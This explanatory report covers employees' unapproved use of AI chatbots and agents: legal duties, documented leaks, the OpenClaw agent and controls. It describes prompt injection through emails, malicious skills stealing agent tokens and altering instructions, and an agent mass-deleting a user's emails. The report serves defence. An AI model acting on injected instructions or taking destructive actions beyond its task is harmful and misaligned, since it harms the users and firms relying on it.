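Many American legal duties depend on the industry. If a clinic employed the clerk and the file listed patients, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) would apply. A clinic may let an outside company handle patient data on its behalf only under a business associate agreement, in which the company agrees to limit its use of the data and to protect it. A personal chatbot account comes without one, so the clerk's act would breach HIPAA unless the clinic had an agreement covering the account or the clerk had first removed the patients' identities by one of HIPAA's approved methods. HIPAA would not cover the furniture maker's wheelchair note, because the company is neither a health-care provider nor an insurer.

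Under HIPAA, an improper disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the data were compromised. The clinic must consider how sensitive the data are, who received them, whether anyone viewed them and how far it has reduced the risk. Written confirmation from the AI provider that it has deleted the data would help show that the risk is reduced. If the clinic can't show a low probability of compromise, it must tell patients within 60 days of discovering the breach.

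Sending a bank's customer data to an unapproved AI service may count as a failure of the safeguards that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires, according to the law firm WSGR. New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms may also apply, because they require written policies on access and data classification. State laws also require organisations to notify affected people, typically within 30 to 90 days, when certain data such as Social Security numbers leak.

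The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also requires brokers to keep copies of communications about their business for at least three years, and investment advisers to keep communications about advice and orders for five. Sorting a customer file in a chatbot probably does not breach these rules, because they cover communications and it is unsettled whether a prompt to a chatbot counts as one. But if an adviser uses a personal account to write to clients, for example through a chatbot connected to private email, the firm has no copy of a message it must keep. If the adviser pastes the chatbot's draft into the firm's own email system, the firm has the message but not the exchange that produced it.

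### Trade secrets and promises to clients

Pasting the customer file could also weaken the company's own rights. American, EU and British law protect a trade secret only if it has value because it is secret and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A customer list can qualify. If a salesperson later took the list to a rival, for example, the rival could argue in court that the company let staff put the list into consumer chatbots and so never took reasonable steps to protect it. One paste does not make the list generally known, and the clerk breaches no duty to an outsider by exposing the company's own secret.

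That argument would be weak if one clerk had broken a rule that the company enforced, because the law requires only reasonable steps. It would be much stronger if half the sales team broke the rule every week and managers knew.

If the secret belongs to someone else, the company may owe the owner damages. Suppose the timber merchant had disclosed its prices under a confidentiality agreement that barred the furniture maker from sharing them with third parties. Pasting the prices into the chatbot would probably breach the agreement, whether or not the provider used them. An agreement that allowed disclosure to service providers bound by similar terms might cover a business account, but would be unlikely to cover a personal one.

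Professional rules are stricter. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. In a 2024 opinion, the association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting such information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter, and said that a general clause in the firm's standard terms is not enough. Partners must also supervise assistants, so if a clerk pasted a client file into such a tool, the firm would have to explain what it had done to prevent that.

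### Legal privilege after *Heppner*

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. In February 2026 a federal court in New York ruled on whether chats with a consumer chatbot qualify, apparently the first American court to do so.

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after he received a grand jury subpoena. His lawyers had not told him to do this. FBI agents seized about 31 of the documents. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them.

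Rakoff found that the chats lacked at least two of the three elements of privilege. They were not communications with a lawyer, which alone defeated the claim. They were not confidential either, because the privacy policy then in force let Anthropic train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff considered the third element, whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but he had done so on his own initiative. Sending his lawyers the results afterwards did not make the chats privileged.

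A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it did not apply because the lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the reports, and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. He disagreed with an earlier ruling from the same district that had protected a client's own preparations.

For employers, the most important part of Rakoff's opinion may be a footnote about information from Heppner's lawyers that Heppner had put into Claude. Rakoff wrote that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. By that reasoning, if the furniture maker's customer file contained a lawyer's advice about a disputed order, pasting the file into a personal account could make the advice available to the customer's lawyers.

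Heppner could waive privilege because it was his own, but a clerk acting without permission may be unable to waive a company's privilege. The US Supreme Court held in 1985, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub*, that this power rests with management. The other side could argue that a company that let its legal advice circulate without controls had not kept it confidential in the first place.

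The ruling does not bind other courts, and lawyers disagree about its reach. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that the court applied ordinary principles and that reading the ruling as an automatic loss of privilege overstates it. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) reads it more broadly, extending the reasoning to some business-grade services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. The objection that a chatbot is not a lawyer would also apply to a business account, but the confidentiality objection might not. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected work product prepared with AI. Rakoff left room for a different result where a lawyer directs the use, because the chatbot might then count as the lawyer's agent.

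### What the EU AI Act requires of organisations that use AI

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, so it adds little to the GDPR's rules on the pasted file. Most of its duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems, but some fall on deployers. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional.

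The wording does not settle whether the furniture maker is the deployer of a chatbot it never approved. The clerk was working, so the exception for personal activity does not fit. But the company has no control over the account, and if it had forbidden the chatbot, it would be odd to say the chatbot was used under the company's authority. The case for treating the company as the deployer would be much stronger if managers knew of the use and relied on the results.

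The Digital Omnibus changed the duties and the dates. The table follows the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Start date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, and a duty to support staff's AI literacy (in a weaker form since July 2026) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes |
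| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; deadline for older generative systems to mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The literacy duty is the most relevant to the clerk. The original Act required organisations to do their best to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among staff. The new text requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course on what not to paste into a chatbot would count towards this. The company could hardly claim to have met the duty if it knew that staff used chatbots and had taught them nothing.

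The law firm Cobalt points out that the postponement of the high-risk duties did not cover the transparency duties. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August. Neither development affects a clerk who asks an AI tool for a list of late deliveries.

A personnel manager who uses a personal chatbot account to rank job applicants creates a harder problem, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. From December 2027, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A company can't meet these duties for an account it doesn't know about. An organisation that uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose may also take on the heavier duties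 of a provider. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market before the start date are exempt from the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies them. For systems intended for public authorities, the final deadline is August 2030.

### What happened in documented cases

The best-documented American case comes from CB Financial Services, the parent of Community Bank in Pennsylvania. The company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the SEC on 11 May, states that the bank learned on 5 May of an incident in which customer information had gone into an unauthorised AI application. The information included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. Two days later the company judged the incident material, meaning important to investors, because of the volume and sensitivity of the data.

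Tearsheet's *Why banks can’t policy their way out of shadow AI* adds that an employee uploaded the file from a personal account on a personal device while preparing a presentation, although the bank offered an approved AI tool. The bank says it contacted the app's provider in time to keep the file out of model training (Pape, 2026, *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*).

WSGR calls this the first such filing to result from unauthorised AI use. Companies must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, not of discovering it. CB filed after two business days. The case shows that an incident can be material without an outside attacker, a disruption or a large loss, since CB expected no material effect on its finances.

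Its next results fit that expectation. Associated Press' *CB Financial Services* (2026) reports second-quarter net income of $4.3 million, or 80 cents a share, and 81 cents without one-off costs. Even if the incident caused all of the one-off costs, it cost CB only roughly $50,000 that quarter. Lawsuits could still raise that figure. By late May several law firms had announced investigations on behalf of customers, and WSGR notes that some states allow fixed damages per person without proof of harm. At $100 per person, damages for a leak affecting 10,000 people would come to $1 million. CB's filing does not give the number of customers affected.

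In Australia, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March 2025. It had ten columns and more than 12,000 rows about applicants to a programme for flood-damaged homes. NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* confirms that the spreadsheet contained data about 2,031 people, including addresses, dates of birth and some health information. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* had reported an early estimate of up to 3,000.

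GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025) reports that the public learned of the breach only in October 2025, nearly seven months after the upload. The authority notified the state's Privacy Commissioner, contacted the people affected and offered them support. It found no evidence that anyone had published the data or that a third party had accessed them, and its account mentions no fine. An independent review recommended stronger policies, clearer decision-making and more regular checks on data security. The authority has since limited manual downloads from some systems and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools.

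The Dutch authority's 2024 warning followed several breach notices from employers. One came from a medical practice where an employee had entered patients' data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. Another concerned a telecoms employee who had entered a file of customers' addresses, which is almost exactly what happened in the furniture maker's example. The authority used these cases to warn other organisations and announced no fines in either case.

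In spring 2023, Korean press reports described three leaks to ChatGPT in Samsung's semiconductor division, involving source code and notes from a meeting. Articles on shadow AI cite this case most often, but it fits the term poorly. The division had begun to allow ChatGPT less than three weeks earlier, so employees were using a permitted tool carelessly. Samsung restricted generative AI on company devices in May 2023. The leaks mainly exposed Samsung's own secrets, and no known fine followed.

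None of these cases produced a known fine for unapproved AI use. This is weak evidence that regulators will be lenient, because the cases are few, investigations can take years, and at least two of the employers acted to contain the damage. A future fine might also be hard to recognise as a response to shadow AI, because no law discussed here penalises shadow AI as such. A regulator would more likely cite poor security, a missing contract or a late notice.

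### Whether an employer is liable for what it did not know or had forbidden

If an employee uses a chatbot despite a ban, the ban helps the employer with some legal duties, but others apply regardless of what the employer knew.

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a regulator may fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach, but need not show that its management knew of it. In a 2024 compensation case against the German company juris, the court held that a company cannot escape liability merely by showing that an employee disobeyed its instructions. The company must show that no breach of its own duties caused the harm. If customers claimed compensation and showed that they had suffered damage, the furniture maker would therefore have to show what it did to make the ban work.

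British law also allows vicarious liability, in which an employer is liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. In the leading data case, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published payroll data on nearly 100,000 colleagues. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta and not the company's business.

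The clerk's position is different, because finding late deliveries is part of the job. Courts have long distinguished a ban on how employees do their work from a limit on what work they do. In an English case from 1862, a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses, but it still had to pay when one driver did so and caused an accident, because he was driving the bus for the company. A rule against chatbots looks like the same kind of ban. A clerk who used a chatbot to prepare the customer list for sale to a rival would be closer to the Morrisons auditor. In either case, the customers would first have to show that the clerk had committed a legal wrong against them.

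American regulators have already penalised firms for staff communications that the firms' own policies forbade. Between December 2021 and late 2024, the SEC charged more than 100 financial firms with failing to keep private messages in which staff discussed business, and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. Many of the firms had banned such messages, but supervisors often sent them too. HIPAA likewise makes a clinic liable for violations that staff commit within the scope of their work. Contracts are usually even stricter. If the furniture maker promised to keep the merchant's prices secret, it normally can't defend itself by saying it did not know what its clerk was doing.

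Some deadlines start when an organisation discovers a breach. Under HIPAA, a clinic discovers a breach when anyone on its staff other than the person who caused it knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. A clinic that avoids looking for chatbot use may therefore miss its 60-day deadline without realising it had started.

Employers are thus not always liable for unapproved use, but they would be liable for many of the breaches that the clerk's act would cause. A ban helps most where liability depends on fault, and regulators can also consider precautions when they set a GDPR fine. WSGR expects claimants to examine whether a company had reasonable AI policies, enforced them and supported them with technical controls. A company that banned unapproved use but let managers ignore the ban would struggle to show that it enforced its policy, and the ban would be evidence that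 it knew of the risk.

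## Unapproved agents, and whether employers should ban or supply AI tools

An unapproved agent is shadow AI that can act in work systems as well as answer questions. Suppose the clerk at the furniture maker, tired of answering supplier emails after hours, installs a free agent on the office computer, connects it to the accounts mailbox and tells it to handle routine questions overnight. The company has set limits on its own assistant but doesn't know this agent exists.

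When a clerk pastes a price list into an unapproved chatbot, the company loses control of that one document, but an unapproved agent remains a risk until someone disconnects it.

| | Unapproved chatbot | Unapproved agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | What the clerk pastes in | Everything in the accounts and files it can reach |
| When it works | When the clerk types | At any hour |
| What it can change | Nothing in work systems | Most things the clerk can change, such as emails and files |
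| Who can redirect it | Whoever wrote the pasted text | Anyone who can send it an email or message |
| What the company must do afterwards | Ask the provider to delete the text | Do the same, cancel every login the agent held and look for altered settings |

Prompt injection, leaks between agents and shadow AI can occur together. The timber merchant's email could make the clerk's agent send out a rival's prices. If the merchant also uses an agent, the two agents could exchange more information than either firm intended, even without an attacker. In both cases the company would have no limits on the clerk's agent and no log to consult.

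### OpenClaw on work computers

OpenClaw is the best-documented example. It began as a hobby project, was released in November 2025 and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) examined it in May 2026, and its *Case Study* (2026) reports that OpenClaw by default has the same privileges as the user account that installs it. On the clerk's computer, it could open any file the clerk can, including the stored keys it uses to log in to other services. In a shared chat channel, it may take instructions from anyone present. It also sends messages and files to the company that runs the underlying model, sometimes without the user realising.

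Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", files of instructions and code that they often download from a public marketplace. The security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as video downloaders and contained software that steals data from Apple computers. The figures don't show how many people installed these skills. IMDA also cites a database that listed more than 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April, over 100 of them rated high severity and over 10 critical. The count is high partly because OpenClaw is popular and closely scrutinised, and developers had already fixed many of the flaws.

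Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes how an attacker could use a malicious skill. A developer installs the skill, which copies the agent's login tokens and changes its saved instructions or scheduled tasks. The attacker then uses the tokens through ordinary interfaces, so the activity looks like legitimate automation. Deleting the skill would not reverse the changed settings, so Microsoft advises companies to rebuild the whole installation if they see anything odd. It considers OpenClaw unsuitable for a standard work computer and concludes that most organisations may do best not to deploy it at all. Microsoft sells many of the controls it recommends, but organisations would not need to buy anything to follow that last suggestion.

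OpenClaw can also do damage without an attacker. Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that the agent began mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta.

An attacker breached Vercel, a web hosting company, through a connected AI tool. An employee's Google Workspace account was linked to an app from Context.ai, which the SANS Institute describes as a supplier of enterprise AI agents. The link used OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an app access to an account without revealing the password. The attacker compromised the app, took over the employee's account and then reached Vercel's internal systems. Vercel said the wider compromise potentially affected hundreds of users at many organisations, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). The case counts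 as shadow AI only if Vercel had not approved the tool. The attacker did not need prompt injection, but the clerk's agent would need the same kind of standing access as the app had.

### How employers reacted

Several employers restricted OpenClaw within months of its release. According to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which quotes a WIRED report, Jason Grad told the 20 employees of his startup, Massive, to keep the tool off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. He called it "unvetted and high-risk". A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Palazzolo reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies also warned staff against installing it on office devices.

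CloudOne Digital banned OpenClaw from all its devices and managed systems in its *Company-Wide Security Alert*, explaining that such tools, unlike typical chatbots, can read files, run commands and connect to email. The notice wrongly gives Moltbook as another name for OpenClaw.

Grad's rule on accounts matters as much as his rule on hardware, because an agent on the clerk's home computer could do the same harm if the clerk connected it to the accounts mailbox.

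It is harder to establish how many employees have made such connections. In BlackFog's survey of UK and US employees, 51% said they had connected AI tools to other work systems or apps without the IT department's approval or oversight. BlackFog sells a product for controlling shadow AI. The figure probably overestimates the use of unapproved agents, because a connection may only let a chatbot read a calendar. It is also unclear whether the 51% refers to all respondents or only to the 49% who used unapproved AI tools. If it refers to all respondents, it must include people who connected an approved tool without permission. If it refers only to users of unapproved tools, about 25% of all respondents had made such a connection (51% of 49%).

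### The arguments for banning and for supplying

Supporters of a ban point out that when a company discovers staff have been pasting client files into a chatbot, it can change its policy but cannot undo the disclosure. Some legal duties also apply however useful the tool or small the mistake. A clinic can breach HIPAA with one careless paste, even if later uses are harmless. Supporters also argue that a company can ban an agent in an evening, as Grad did, and vet it later.

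Supporters of supplying tools, including the consultancy KPMG, which advises companies on AI, reply that a ban does not remove workers' reasons for using AI. KPMG's *Shadow AI already here* describes workers who turn to outside tools because they find them faster or more capable than their employer's, or because their employer provides none. If the employer forbids these tools, supporters argue, staff will use them on their own phones, where the company has no contract with the provider and no record of what the provider received. Someone who fears dismissal is also less likely to report a mistake, which could delay the company when it has 72 hours to notify a regulator. An approved tool would bring the same work under a contract.

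The argument for supplying AI tools assumes that bans lead employees to hide their use. Much of the evidence for this assumption comes from surveys of attitudes. In BlackFog's survey, for example, 60% thought unsanctioned tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Such answers don't show how the same employees behaved before and after a ban.

Records of how staff behaved give the premise some support. Many of the financial firms that the SEC penalised over private messages had banned them, but staff and supervisors sent them anyway. A ban on a convenient tool can therefore fail for years if managers ignore the ban. But the cases don't show whether staff would have sent fewer private messages without a ban.

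In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries before and after the block. Italian developers produced about half as much code in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, the use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose in Italy. This is good evidence that some people evade a block within days, but weaker evidence about workplace bans, because Italians who got round the block did not risk their jobs.

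Even if a ban pushes some AI use where the employer can't see it, it may still reduce the number of people disclosing data. Suppose 50 people at the furniture maker paste company data into chatbots on their work computers. After a ban, 35 stop and 15 switch to their phones, so 70% fewer people are disclosing data. A company can't easily tell whether more people stopped or switched, because its monitoring software would show a fall from 50 to zero either way. It would need anonymous surveys before and after the ban, or a comparison with offices that had no ban.

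Supplying a tool doesn't guarantee that staff will use it either, as the Community Bank incident showed. In Verizon's data, the share of users with non-corporate accounts fell only slightly in a year, but the data covers companies with many different policies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of supplying tools.

A ban on unapproved agents is easier to enforce than a ban on chatbots, and it prevents greater harm. A company can't stop an employee from retyping a paragraph into a chatbot on a phone, so a chatbot ban depends largely on employees' cooperation. An agent that runs outside the company's computers needs continuing access to a work account, and the company can set its mail system to refuse outside apps that an administrator has not approved. This setting doesn't stop an agent that runs on an employee's office computer and uses a browser where the employee is already logged in. An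 employer could reasonably supply a chatbot for everyday writing and forbid staff to connect any agent it has not reviewed.

### What the Five Eyes agencies and Singapore recommend

In joint guidance, the Five Eyes agencies (ASD's ACSC and its four foreign counterparts) advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider first whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead. Read strictly, this would rule out an agent in the furniture maker's accounts mailbox, even an approved one. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice about which tasks to entrust to agents.

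Singapore's guidance leaves more to the organisation's judgement. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to weigh how sensitive the data are, whether they can reverse the agent's actions and how much freedom it has, then decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. An agent that schedules meetings would pass more easily than one that emails outsiders. The framework is voluntary, and IMDA first published it in January and revised it in May. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the revision drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added advice on agents' identities and on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the framework now also covers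 agents supplied by third parties.

Microsoft and IMDA both advise anyone who must test OpenClaw to use a separate machine or isolated environment, with accounts created for the purpose. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes one such setup from the internet company Cloudflare, in which the agent runs in a small virtual computer that disappears when the task ends. An agent tested this way can't reach the clerk's real mailbox, so it can't answer the clerk's real suppliers. IMDA calls this an unavoidable trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and wants users to make it deliberately instead of accepting the default settings.

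Nvidia and others have released versions of OpenClaw that they describe as more secure. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) tells organisations to check for themselves whether these versions meet their requirements.

### Five controls and their limits

ASD's ACSC recommends that organisations keep a registry of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents running on their systems. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry. Microsoft publishes searches that find OpenClaw on company devices by looking for its current and former names. These would probably find the clerk's copy, but would miss an agent with an unfamiliar name or one on a home computer. Refusing unknown keys works even if nobody has found the agent, but it fails if the agent logs in as the clerk.

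If each agent has its own account, the company can tell from the mail log whether the clerk or the agent sent a message, and can suspend the agent without locking the clerk out. IMDA also wants each identity tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and advises against letting users give an agent more authority than they have themselves. It acknowledges that current identity systems fit agents poorly, because they were designed for individual users with fixed permissions. If one agent serves both the clerk and the workshop manager, it may be unclear whose permissions apply. An unapproved agent usually operates under its user's identity.

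**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a thief can use a stolen login key. If a company replaces its keys every 90 days, a key stolen at a random moment works for another 45 days on average. With one-hour keys, the average is 30 minutes. IMDA's OpenClaw study goes further and recommends that a separate program hold the real keys, as in the healthcare company's design that Maiti describes. This protects the key, but a hijacked agent can still send a harmful request, and the program will add the key unless a rule forbids that request.

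IMDA recommends sending all of an agent's outside connections through one checkpoint, which allows only approved destinations and can inspect what passes. But an agent that relies on an outside model must send that model text to work, so the checkpoint has to leave this route open. Filters that look for fixed patterns also miss paraphrases, which made up most of the leaks classified in the AgentLeak study. Other system settings can silently override a network rule, so IMDA advises companies to test the checkpoint by having the agent attempt something forbidden.

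A log can show which agent sent a file and when, if it is kept. By default, OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder, which the computer clears at every restart. ASD's ACSC recommends running agents in environments where they can't write to the logs, so that a hijacked agent can't delete the record of its actions. The agencies also warn that agents' logs are long and repetitive, and that some tools act where the company doesn't monitor them. Even a complete log usually reveals a theft only after the data has been taken.

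Most of these controls work best on agents the company has approved. For the clerk's agent, the inventory and the block on unapproved apps matter most, because the company can't give an identity or a short-lived key to an agent it hasn't found.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

ASD's ACSC advises organisations to monitor an agent's user prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning. The prompts also reveal what employees were thinking about. The clerk might ask the approved assistant how to word a request for sick leave, or whether a manager's message amounts to bullying. In terms of contextual integrity, monitoring adds a receiver, the security team, whom the clerk may not have expected. It also creates another copy of sensitive company data that an attacker might find.

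Employers can also use such records for purposes other than security, since data about how people work can be valuable to them. For example, Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta planned to capture employees' mouse movements and clicks in certain applications to train its AI models. Staff who expect their employer to read everything they type also have a reason to use their own phones, as they do under a ban.

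A company can monitor staff less intrusively by recording which programs connect to work accounts and where they send data, and reading the text of prompts only after an alert. It should tell staff what it records and who may read it. The furniture maker could find the clerk's overnight agent this way without reading the clerk's questions. But it would be less likely to notice a price list that someone paraphrased in a message to an approved service.
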